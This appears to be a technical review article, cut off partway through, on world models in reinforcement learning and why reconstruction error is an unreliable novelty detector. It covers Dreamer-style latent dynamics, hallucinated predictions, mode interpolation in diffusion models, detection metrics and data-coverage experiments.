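# Hallucinating world models and the limits of reconstruction error as a novelty detector

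## What is a world model, and what can a novelty detector measure in it?

A world model is a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from the agent's history and next action. Engineers build such models for robots, vehicles and game-playing programs, mainly because practising in the simulator is cheaper than practising in the world. The model can also serve as a monitor. Because it has learned what normally follows what, a large gap between its output and the incoming observations may mean that the agent has entered a situation that training never covered. A novelty detector is a program that measures this gap and raises an alarm when it grows too large. The simplest gap to compute is reconstruction error, the difference between an image and the model's redrawing of it. The published evidence on whether a monitor can rely on reconstruction error is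 mixed.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the basic loop. An agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and uses it to update an internal state. The agent then chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns a state into an action, and the environment returns the next observation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

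The training distribution consists of the observations and actions that occur during training, and how often each occurs. Training improves the policy on this distribution and does not constrain it elsewhere, but a neural network still returns an action for any image. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, point out that learned controllers often overfit to their training environment, and that wear, weather or the behaviour of others can change the environment after deployment. One of their policies, for a simulated lunar lander, earned an average reward of 213.5 under ordinary conditions and 81.0 after they altered the power of the engines. They chose alterations mild enough that the policy would not fail outright soon afterwards.

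A state can also be novel when nothing in the world has changed, because the model's training data depends on the agent's policy. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MiniGrid, a set of small worlds made of square tiles. An agent that always walks from left to right through a door has no reason to turn round, so its world model rarely gets an image of the back of the door. The detector flags that view as novel. In a test where the intended novelty was a disabled goal, training the agent from both sides of the map raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

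### One time step, from history to redrawn image

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber popularised training a controller inside a compressed model of its environment (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced PlaNet, whose recurrent state-space model combines a deterministic memory with a random component. The Dreamer agents inherited that design. The account below follows DreamerV2, which *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presented as the first agent to reach human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games while learning its behaviour purely inside a world model.

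At each time step, before the new image arrives, the model updates its memory, which summarizes the history so far. It combines its previous memory, its previous latent state (the compressed code for the scene) and the action just taken into the new memory, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. Another network then uses only $h_t$ to compute a probability distribution over latent states, $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. The papers call this predicted latent the prior.

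When the camera delivers the image $x_t$, the encoder combines it with the memory $h_t$ to compute a new distribution, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, called the inferred latent, or posterior. The decoder then turns $h_t$ and a sample of $z_t$ into a reconstructed image, $\hat x_t$, and smaller networks estimate the reward and the probability that the episode is over. Because the decoder uses the memory as well as the sample, the reconstruction can contain what is usually in a place as well as what the camera has just recorded there.

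When the agent practises, the model receives no camera images. It feeds each predicted latent back into the memory to predict the next one, which produces a sequence called a rollout. DreamerV2 trains its policy on rollouts of 15 steps without decoding them into images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) shows decoded rollouts from DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, with 45 frames predicted from 5 real ones.

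Training minimises one sum over all time steps, averaged over latent states drawn from the encoder. Without a small term for the end of an episode, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big]$$

The image term, $-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, is smaller when the model reconstructs the image more accurately. DreamerV2 treats every pixel as a Gaussian variable with unit variance, so this term equals half the squared pixel difference plus a constant. Training therefore directly reduces reconstruction error and weights every pixel equally. Murphy notes that, as a result, a model with limited capacity may learn to predict a large background well and neglect a small moving object that matters far more for control.

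The reward term, $-\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, trains the encoder to produce latent states from which the model can predict the reward $r_t$. This encourages the encoder to keep information about goals and hazards even when they fill few pixels.

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two latent distributions, $\sum q \ln (q/p)$. It is zero when they coincide and grows when the inferred latent puts its weight on something the predicted latent had made improbable. Hafner and colleagues use it both to train the predicted latent to match the inferred one and to discourage the encoder from including detail that the memory cannot forecast. DreamerV2 gives the first purpose a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. DreamerV3 stops training on this term whenever it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that the model does not make its latent states easy to forecast by leaving out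 information. Some divergence is therefore expected even in familiar states, and a monitor of such a model needs to learn the usual level before it can classify a value as high.

### Four quantities

A monitor attached to this machinery can compute at least four different things, and discussions of "the model's error" often run them together.

| Quantity | What the monitor compares | Needs the new observation? |
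|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The new image, and the picture decoded from the inferred latent | Yes |
| Pixel prediction error | The new image, and the picture decoded from the predicted latent | Yes |
| Latent surprise | The inferred latent distribution and the predicted one, by KL divergence | Yes |
| Self-consistency | A predicted latent, and the latent that results from decoding it and encoding the picture again | No |

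Reconstruction error involves no forecast, because the encoder has already received the image that the decoder must redraw. A model that has not learned how scenes change over time could therefore still score well. Self-consistency differs from the other measures because no camera image exists for the imagined moment during a rollout, so the monitor can only check the model against itself.

Published names for scores do not always follow these distinctions. Zollicoffer and colleagues test a score called PP-Mare, the mean absolute pixel difference between the pictures decoded from the predicted and inferred latents. They describe it as a reconstruction error technique, but it is closer to latent surprise measured in pixels, because neither picture is the observation. If the two pictures match but both leave out an object that is in the observation, PP-Mare is zero, while reconstruction error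 and pixel prediction error are positive.

Not every world model supplies all four. Murphy surveys models that predict rewards, values or future latent states but have no decoder, so they have no reconstruction error to measure. Diffusion models that generate the next image directly lack the latent states, so Zollicoffer and colleagues could not compute their latent score on one and used PP-Mare instead. According to Murphy, the latest Dreamer combines a tokenizer (an encoder and decoder for single images) with a video diffusion model that works on the latent codes. Reconstruction error in that design tests only the tokenizer, not the part that predicts the future.

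### A door and a lava tile

Suppose an agent in a tile world fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The tile behind the door was bare floor throughout training, but after deployment it is lava, and stepping on it ends the episode. This simplifies a case that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested in MiniGrid, and the numbers here are only for illustration.

The agent opens the door. The model's memory contains the key, the door and the act of opening, and its predicted latent decodes to a clean picture of an open door with floor behind it. The camera image shows lava where the model predicted floor. If the picture consists of 36 equal tiles and lava pixels differ from floor pixels by half the brightness scale, the average pixel prediction error is only 0.5/36, or about 0.014, because the one tile that matters is averaged with 35 that the model predicted correctly.

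No lava occurred in training, so the training loss does not determine how the encoder handles this image. The encoder may map it to the nearest familiar code, "floor". The inferred latent then agrees with the predicted one, latent surprise stays near zero, and the decoder redraws floor, again with an average error of 0.014. The result is a hallucination, a plausible picture that does not match the scene. Alternatively, the encoder may produce an unusual code, and latent surprise jumps. The decoder may then smear several tiles, which raises reconstruction error, or it may combine known colours and edges into a fairly accurate copy of the lava. Reconstruction error is then low even though the state is new to the model, because the network generalised well.

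If the agent plans three steps ahead from the hallucinated floor, each predicted latent decodes to floor, and each decoded picture encodes back to floor. The rollout is perfectly self-consistent, even though the plan leads through the lava. A self-consistency check can catch a rollout that drifts into incoherent scenes, but it can't catch a mistake that stays coherent.

A different change to the same world reverses the scores. In this case, which Zollicoffer and colleagues also include, the floor is back to normal but the door stays shut even when the agent uses the right key. Reconstruction error should not rise, because a closed door is a familiar sight. But the model predicted an open door. If a single latent variable encodes the door, with a predicted probability of 0.95 for "open" and an inferred probability of 0.95 for "closed", the divergence is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65 nats. It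 would have been zero if the door had opened as predicted.

### Appearance, dynamics and duration

The lava and the broken door illustrate a distinction that Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) define formally in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. A sensory anomaly, or novelty of appearance, changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly, or novelty of dynamics, changes the transition function $P(S' \mid S, A)$, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an agent trained by day but operating at night as an example of the first, and a change in the friction of a car's tyres as an example of the second. *DEEDEE* (2025) makes the same distinction between sensor noise and changes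 in wind or gravity.

In practice the two kinds of novelty overlap. Danesh and Fern observe that a corrupted sensor changes what the policy does, and so changes what happens next. Lava is novel in both ways, since it looks new and has a new effect. Some observation faults are invisible in any single image. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a delayed camera feed, where an image from a few steps earlier can look entirely plausible on its own. Only a comparison with the history and the actions can reveal the delay.

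Duration matters as well. Zollicoffer and colleagues reserve the word novelty for a permanent shift in observations or dynamics and exclude one-off errors. Nasvytis and colleagues add that real faults tend to persist in a structured way: a smudge on a lens produces a run of readings that are all wrong in the same manner, each perhaps only slightly. Their remedy is to accumulate evidence. With $A_t$ for the anomaly score at step $t$ and $\bar A$ for its average on familiar data, the monitor updates

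$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Take a threshold of 2, starting from zero. A single odd frame that scores 1.5 above average does not reach it. A smudge that adds 0.3 at every step does so at the seventh. Slow changes are the hard case for any monitor that looks for sudden outliers. When the dynamics shift gradually, as in one of the test conditions of *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the first steps after the onset closely resemble normal operation, and such a monitor responds only after the effect has built up.

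### How to score a detector

Three measures recur in this literature, and an example with eight time steps shows how they differ. The detector's scores are 1, 3, 2 and 4 while the world is familiar, and 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6 after it changes.

AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so scoring steps at random would give about 0.5. Here the novel step scores higher in 13 of the 16 novel-familiar pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

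The false alarm rate and the detection delay depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 3.2, the detector raises a false alarm on one in four familiar steps and detects the change one step after it begins. At 4.5, it raises no false alarms, but the delay grows to two steps. The AUROC is the same in both cases. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore object that AUROC gives no rule for when to stop the agent, and they report detection time alongside it. If a detector never fires, they count the delay as the full length of the episode. The design of the score can also cause a delay. Danesh and Fern note that a detector that compares observations with forecasts made ten steps earlier needs at least ten steps to detect a change.

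False alarm rates are hard to compare across papers because the unit varies. Danesh and Fern count the fraction of normal time steps that trigger an alarm, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues set a target for the fraction of normal episodes that do. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate per step would raise at least one false alarm in 87% of normal 200-step episodes.

### The assumption behind reconstruction error

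A monitor that relies on reconstruction error works only if a model trained on familiar data reconstructs unfamiliar data badly. Danesh and Fern give the usual reasoning in their review of earlier work. An autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to copy their input, learns to reconstruct normal data. An outlier most likely comes from a different distribution, so it produces a high loss.

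The training loss does not guarantee that reconstruction error rises on novel images. Its image term rewards low error on the training images but does not penalise low error on others. Whether error rises outside the training distribution depends on how the network generalises, what the decoder fills in from memory, and how much of the picture the novelty occupies, so it has to be tested by experiment. Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted the reconstruction errors of a trained agent's model in the familiar MiniGrid world and in the world with lava, and reported that no threshold, even a tuned one, appeared to separate them. They judged this from a plot of one small gridworld, which is enough to show that the assumption can fail but gives little evidence of how often it does.

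## Why does a world model draw a plausible but wrong picture of an unfamiliar state?

A world model's encoder, decoder and dynamics network (the part that computes the predicted latent) each return an output for every input, however far that input is from the training data. For an unfamiliar state, the output often looks like an ordinary scene, which is harder for a monitor to detect than noise would be. Each part of the model can make the output look ordinary in its own way.

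*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a case that involves only the encoder and decoder. A world model may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the correct positions but with the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics network then predicts the future as if those walls were real.

### From an unfamiliar image to a familiar picture

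The decoder learns only to turn the codes of training images back into those images. Suppose the training mazes have just four layouts. A decoder might store the four layouts whole and use the code to choose among them, or it might learn to draw each wall separately. Both can reach the same training loss, but only a decoder that draws walls separately could draw a fifth layout.

The encoder may lose the fifth layout before the decoder is involved. In Hansen and Wang's model, the encoder compresses an image of 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) into 4,096. Many images must therefore share a code, or nearly so, and training determines only which details of the training images survive. Suppose that the presence or absence of a wall at two particular spots is enough to tell the four training layouts apart. An encoder that records only those two spots and the agent's position,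 which varied throughout training, then allows perfect reconstruction of every training image. The four layouts cover every combination of walls at the two spots, so the fifth must match one of them there. It receives that layout's code, and the decoder draws that layout's walls with the agent in the right place. Real encoders keep far more detail, but perfect reconstruction in training does not rule out this failure.

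Training on masked frames may also make the model more likely to substitute walls, though Hansen and Wang did not test this. They hide up to 90% of the patches in each training frame and compute the loss only on the hidden ones, so the encoder and decoder learn to complete a scene from partial evidence. The usual completion is correct in a familiar maze but may be wrong in an unfamiliar one.

In the Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3, the history can also outweigh the image, because the encoder combines the new image with the model's memory. With $\beta = 1$, the inferred latent that minimises the image and KL terms of the training loss at one time step is

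$$q^*(z_t) \propto p(z_t \mid h_t)\, p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t),$$

which is Bayes' rule, with the predicted latent as the starting belief and the image as the evidence. Suppose that the memory makes an empty floor 99% likely and a small object on the floor 1% likely, and that the object is really there. It covers nine pixels, or 27 colour values, and each differs from the floor by half the brightness scale. With DreamerV2's unit variance, the image favours the object by ½ × 27 × 0.5², or 3.4 nats, which is a factor of about 29. The odds of an empty floor fall from 99 to 1 to about 99 to 29, so the inferred latent still gives the empty floor a probability of 77%, and the decoder will probably leave the object out. If the object were three times as large, the factor would be about 25,000 and the probability of an empty floor would fall to 0.4%.

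This calculation describes an ideal encoder that already has a code for the object, which a trained encoder only approximates. The problem also depends on the model's design. Hansen and Wang follow Dreamer 4 in training the encoder and decoder first and then freezing them, so the dynamics network's forecast cannot influence the code of a new image.

### A car that jumps out of the hazard

The dynamics network can produce a familiar scene even when the encoder has made no mistake. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model's training data consisted of images and steering commands, but did not include the car entering the purple rectangle.

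They then had the model imagine a sequence of commands that leads into the rectangle. The imagined car enters, and in the next picture it is outside again, in a safe place. No steering command could do this. In their experiments the car travels at 1 m/s with a time step of 0.05 s, so it moves 5 cm per step.

The jump comes from the training data, where every latent that the dynamics network learned to output belonged to a picture with the car outside the rectangle. The network had no example of a car at the edge with a command to drive in, and its output landed among the latents it had learned to produce. The decoder then drew one of those scenes accurately. A classifier that detects hazards from the latent labels the imagined state safe, which is correct for the position shown in the picture, but the actual car would be somewhere else.

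In such a case, the predicted latent alone gives a monitor little evidence that anything is wrong. Seo and colleagues measured this in a second version of the task, where the hazard was any position more than 0.6 m from the centre line and the training data were 1,000 trajectories that never entered it. They estimated how common each latent was in training, treated rare ones as hazards, and trained a function to judge whether the car could still stay safe. The function identified 56% of the unsafe states. When they instead estimated how common each latent-action pair was, the figure rose to 87%, because a command to drive into the hazard is rare even where the latent is common. Their own safety filter therefore scores transitions and treats very uncertain ones as failures.

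*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull towards familiar scenes in the recurrent state-space model that the earlier Dreamer agents use. The researchers trained models on four simulated control tasks and ran 50-step rollouts, some from unfamiliar states. They then projected the latents onto two dimensions and plotted the typical direction of movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar states bent towards the paths that training had covered well. By contrast, a model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly, without images, became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state, so its errors were easy to notice.

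Such a pull hides the model's error. If each step of a rollout removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the familiar region, only 12% of the distance is left after 20 steps, wherever the real system has gone. Berger and colleagues report that the spread among an ensemble of predictors shrank along such rollouts while the gap between their predictions and the true environment grew. Where the familiar region also had high reward, the model overestimated the reward. They describe the plots as observations, not definitive findings, and the two models in their main comparison ran in similar but not identical cheetah simulators.

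*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that, in four kinds of world model, uncertainty estimates computed from the prediction stay low for situations the model has never encountered.

### When the output becomes the input

*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes exposure bias, a mismatch between training and rollouts. In training the model continues from real frames, but in a rollout it continues from its own predictions, so small errors compound. If each step enlarges the existing error by 10% and adds 0.01, the error is 0.01 after one step, 0.16 after ten and 11.6 after fifty.

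Errors can grow beyond the length of the training sequences. *LongForcing* (2026) points out that a loss computed on short sequences cannot measure a failure that first occurs later. If training uses five-second clips and the scene starts to drift in the eighth second, the training loss does not change. The symptoms listed in the paper include shifts in position and colour, blur, noise and movements that no longer match the actions.

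*BAgger* (2025) addresses exposure bias through training. It generates a video that drifts away from a real first frame, then reverses it. The reversed video starts with degraded frames and ends with the real one, so the model can learn from it how to recover from its own mistakes. The degradation it targets includes excessive colour saturation, smoothing and loss of motion, all of which a monitor might detect. The jumping car is harder to detect because each frame stays sharp.

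### Blends of training scenes

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, can make errors for another reason. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained one on images with three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with probability 0.5. No training image contained two shapes of the same kind, but a small fraction of the generated images did.

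One proposed cause is mode interpolation, in which the model generates points that lie between separate clusters, or modes, of training data. In the simplest example, the data are numbers in three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 of these numbers also generated numbers in the gaps between the clusters, where the true distribution has almost no probability.

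A diffusion model learns the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, at each noise level and uses it to move a noisy sample towards the data. The score gives the direction in which probability increases fastest. Without noise, the true score in this example is about −189 at 1.49 and +189 at 1.51, so it pushes a sample strongly towards 1 or 2. A neural network learns a smoother curve whose values are small over a wider stretch around 1.5, so a sample that arrives there late in the denoising process may stay there. Aithal and colleagues found fewer such samples when they used more training data, more denoising steps or clusters that were further apart. In two dimensions, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

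Later work supports the account. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) adopts it and tries to sharpen the score between clusters. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested it by making the learned score smoother in two ways, with a stronger penalty on the network's weights and with less training data. Both increased the number of hallucinations. They also derived a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to a point at distance $\delta$ from the data:

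$$p_\theta(x) \ge C_b \exp\!\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

Here $C_b$ is the lowest probability density at the edge of the data, $S$ limits the size of the learned score and $L$ limits how fast the score can change. A smooth score has a small $L$, which raises the minimum probability that must fall outside the data. A larger $L$ lowers only this minimum, so the bound alone does not prove that a sharper score reduces hallucinations. But in the paper's experiments, adding a loss term that discourages smoothness cut hallucinations by up to about a quarter.

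*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not all interpolations are hallucinations, and that users can deliberately steer a model to combine attributes in ways absent from its training data. A world model that drew the fifth maze correctly would also be combining familiar parts in a new way.

Mode interpolation cannot explain every case above, because Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample with almost no probability under the real data. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies that definition to the latent codes of videos. A single picture of the car in a safe place is probable, so it counts as a hallucination only if the definition takes the preceding frames into account. *MEND* (2026) uses a definition that fits world models better. A predicted latent is a hallucination if it lies outside the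 set of next states that the environment's rules allow, for example if it shows an agent on the far side of a wall that the agent cannot pass through. *MEND* also finds that hallucination is local and becomes more concentrated as it grows, so an average over the whole latent state may hide it.

### Hallucination across 210 tasks

Most of these studies examine one mechanism at a time. Hansen and Wang tried to measure hallucination at every stage of one model and to find a common cause. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, manipulation, navigation and arcade games. Its 65,600 trajectories include actions and rewards, and come from random, expert and human players, among others. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

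They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual hallucination** occurs when the encoder and decoder redraw an observation incorrectly, as with the maze, before the model has predicted anything.
- **Action-marginalized hallucination** occurs when the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect it, they shuffle the actions among held-out test sequences and divide the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio below 1.1 means that the model largely ignores the action.
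- **Scene-diverging hallucination** occurs when a rollout includes a physically implausible event, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

They also propose three scores that predict these failures without labels or further training. The round-trip residual is the self-consistency measure from the table of four quantities above, here for a predicted latent $\hat z$:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert$$

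The other two scores use the way the dynamics network generates a latent. It starts from random noise and refines it in $K$ small steps, and at each step $k$ it estimates the final result, $\hat x_1^{(k)}$. Flow instability, $u_f$, measures how much this estimate still moves in the second half of the steps. Inter-seed variance, $u_s$, measures how much the results differ when the process starts from $N$ different samples of noise. In symbols, their descriptions amount to

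$$u_f = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{k > K/2} \lVert \hat x_1^{(k)} - \hat x_1^{(k-1)} \rVert, \qquad u_s = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $N$ results. Flow instability resembles a detector by Aithal and colleagues, who found that a hallucinated image keeps changing unusually strongly in the last denoising steps.

All three scores rise when a lot is moving in the scene, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by $m$, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next, so that $u^{\text{norm}} = u/m$. For example, a residual of 0.6 in a fast game with $m = 0.5$ becomes 1.2, while a residual of 0.3 in a slow task with $m = 0.1$ becomes 3.

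They compared the scores with rollout quality on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. They measured quality as the rollout's PSNR minus that of a trivial forecast that repeats the last real frame. PSNR is a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold reduction in squared pixel error. Higher scores went with worse rollouts, and the Spearman rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.80 for all three scores.

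They also tested whether the scores identify cases where the model ignores actions or its rollouts are no better than the repeated frame. The table gives the AUROC values, aggregated by task.

| Score | Actions ignored | Rollout no better than repeated frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, normalised | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, normalised | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, normalised | 0.873 | 0.934 |
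| Flow instability, not normalised | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Hansen and Wang write that their scores consistently do better than motion, but on poor rollouts motion alone reaches 0.927, slightly above the round-trip residual. The choice of baseline may explain this, because a repeated frame is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing by $m$ raises the scores in those scenes. Some of the agreement between the scores and rollout quality, including the correlation of 0.80, may therefore come from motion, which affects both. The scores' advantage over motion is clearer for ignored actions, at 0.07 to 0.08.

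Neither label covers perceptual hallucination, although Hansen and Wang designed the round-trip residual to detect it. A clean picture of the wrong maze could come through the round trip nearly unchanged, like the imagined floor in the lava example, so the results in the table do not show that the residual would detect the maze error.

### What more data repaired

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage. They support this with two interventions that change the data but not the architecture.

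The first intervention changes how often the model trains on each task. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of the training data and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7%. Each part of the model was trained for a further 30,000 steps with all tasks sampled equally often. Reconstruction improved by 0.44 dB, rollouts improved by 0.88 dB (about 18% less squared error), and all three hallucination scores fell. The extra steps alone do not seem to explain the gains. When only the dynamics network trained with the new sampling, and the encoder and decoder trained for the same number of extra steps with the old sampling, reconstruction changed by −0.01 dB.

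The other intervention adds data from the ten tasks that the model had not been trained on. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and trained the model further on each set, together with data from ten familiar tasks. In the "curiosity" method, the model generates possible trajectories, and the agent carries out the one with the highest normalised round-trip residual. To measure how useful the model was for control, they had a planner use it to choose actions and scaled the planner's score from 0 to 1. An agent that acts at random scores 0.118.

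| Data from the unseen tasks | Reconstruction PSNR (dB) | Rollout gain over repeated frame (dB) | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Without new data, the rollouts had roughly 18 times the squared error of a repeated frame. After the model trained on fifty trajectories from almost any source, its rollouts had less error than the repeated frame. The encoder and decoder had to learn from the new data too, because the dynamics network cannot compensate if they misrepresent the scene. When Hansen and Wang trained only the dynamics network on the random trajectories, the rollout gain stayed at −11.3 dB.

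Data from random actions, or from no actions at all, greatly improved the rollouts but lowered the planner's score. The model may have learned what the new tasks look like without learning what purposeful actions do in them. The planner's scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between data sources mean little.

### Is coverage the main cause?

The new trajectories are the best evidence for Hansen and Wang's conclusion. Adding data from the missing tasks removed most of the error without any change to the architecture or the number of parameters, so the missing data was a cause of the failures on those tasks. In their comparison, tokenizers trained on much larger datasets also reconstructed the unseen tasks far better.

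The evidence for the coverage account is weaker for tasks the model had already been trained on. Equal sampling brought a real but modest improvement, and the number of training frames for a task barely predicts whether the model hallucinates on it, with AUROC values of 0.596 and 0.534. Frame counts are a crude measure of coverage, so these results do not refute the account. An adventure game, for example, needs far more frames to cover than a swinging pendulum, which looks much the same in every frame. Still, "more data" is too simple a remedy, and a better measure of coverage has to describe which states and actions the data includes.

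Hansen and Wang did not vary the architecture, the number of parameters or the main training objective while holding the data fixed, so their experiments cannot show how much coverage matters relative to these other causes. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots, whose sensors are noisy and reveal only part of the scene. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that video models trained on recordings of real robot arms also hallucinate, generating future frames that conflict with physical reality. Seo and colleagues add that predictions can be imprecise or biased even for states that count as familiar.

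Other recent work gives more weight to architecture and training objective. Berger and colleagues' recurrent models returned to familiar scenes, while their model without images became unstable. A lack of data may explain why both kinds of model were wrong, but not why only one kind made plausible errors. Bhosale and colleagues reduced hallucinations by changing the loss, and the work on exposure bias also focuses on how models are trained.

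*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) distinguishes errors on familiar trajectories, which arise because the model continues from its own output, from errors in "holes", which are regions outside the training data. According to one of its theorems, training on rollouts reduces only the errors on familiar trajectories. Average prediction error then falls, but a planner that enters a hole fails as before. The proof assumes that training on rollouts never reaches the states that lead into holes. This assumption seems reasonable for a real hazard that no recording contains, but less certain when the model's own errors carry it into unfamiliar latent states during training.

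Two studies of physics in video models show that these causes are hard to separate. *PhysWeep* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that video models succeed within their training range but imitate particular training cases outside it, much as the maze model falls back on a known layout. It tests whether generated motion stays tied to such cases, but in 110 attempts outside the range, one model produced only one pendulum clip that passed the study's checks. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that a model can reproduce a law of motion and still fail to infer an object's state from one frame, or fail to carry that state into the next stretch of video. A single frame shows where a pendulum is but not how fast it is moving, so training on more pendulum recordings would not supply the missing speed.

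Coverage therefore seems to explain much of where a world model goes wrong, while architecture and objective influence what the mistake looks like and how far it spreads. How much each contributes in a large model is still unknown. In one set of experiments, Bhosale and colleagues varied the amount of data, the regularisation and the loss, but their data were numbers drawn from three clusters, with no actions or sequence of events to predict.

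## When does reconstruction error stay low in an unfamiliar state?

Reconstruction error can stay low in an unfamiliar state for two opposite reasons. The model may reconstruct the new scene accurately, which leaves little error. Or it may substitute a familiar scene, as it did for the maze with the wrong walls. The error then depends on how much the substituted scene differs from the real one, so it may be tiny or very large.

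Both problems are well known in anomaly detection, where a model trains only on normal images, such as undamaged products or healthy lungs, and must then flag defects or disease. *BoRAD* (Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls copying the "identical shortcut". It calls substitution "mis-reconstruction", which happens when a model trained on many kinds of product redraws one kind to look like another.

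Designers of anomaly detectors often want the model to replace an abnormal input with a normal one. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, write a diseased image as $X_a = X_n + \delta$, a healthy image plus a lesion. Their ideal model returns the healthy image $X_n$ whether the patient is healthy or diseased, so the squared error is zero for a healthy patient and $\delta^2$ for a diseased one. For the diseased patient, this reconstruction is plausible but wrong, and comparing it with the scan reveals the lesion. So a world model can hallucinate and still set off a detector based on reconstruction error.

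### Zero error far from the training data

Even a very simple model can copy its input. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) builds on a 1988 result by Bourlard and Kamp. It begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by keeping only the few directions along which the data vary most.

Let the columns of $V_d$ be the $d$ directions that PCA keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For a data point $x$, written as a row and measured from the average of the data, the code is $xV_d$ and the reconstruction is $xV_dV_d^T$. Now take any point $a = cV_d^T$, which is a combination of the kept directions with weights $c$. Because $V_d^TV_d$ is the identity matrix,

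$$aV_dV_d^T = cV_d^TV_dV_d^T = cV_d^T = a.$$

The model reproduces $a$ exactly, however large $c$ is. If $a$ starts at the outer edge of the training data and moves outwards along the kept directions, its distance from every training point grows without limit while its reconstruction error stays at zero.

For example, suppose the training points lie on the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the model encodes each point as a single number, its position along the direction (1, 1). The point (100, 100) is about 140 units from the nearest training point, but the model reconstructs it with zero error because it lies on the same line. The point (1, 0) is only 0.7 units from the nearest training point, but the model reconstructs it as (0.5, 0.5), a mean squared error of 0.25. A detector based on this error would flag (1, 0) as novel before it flagged (100, 100).

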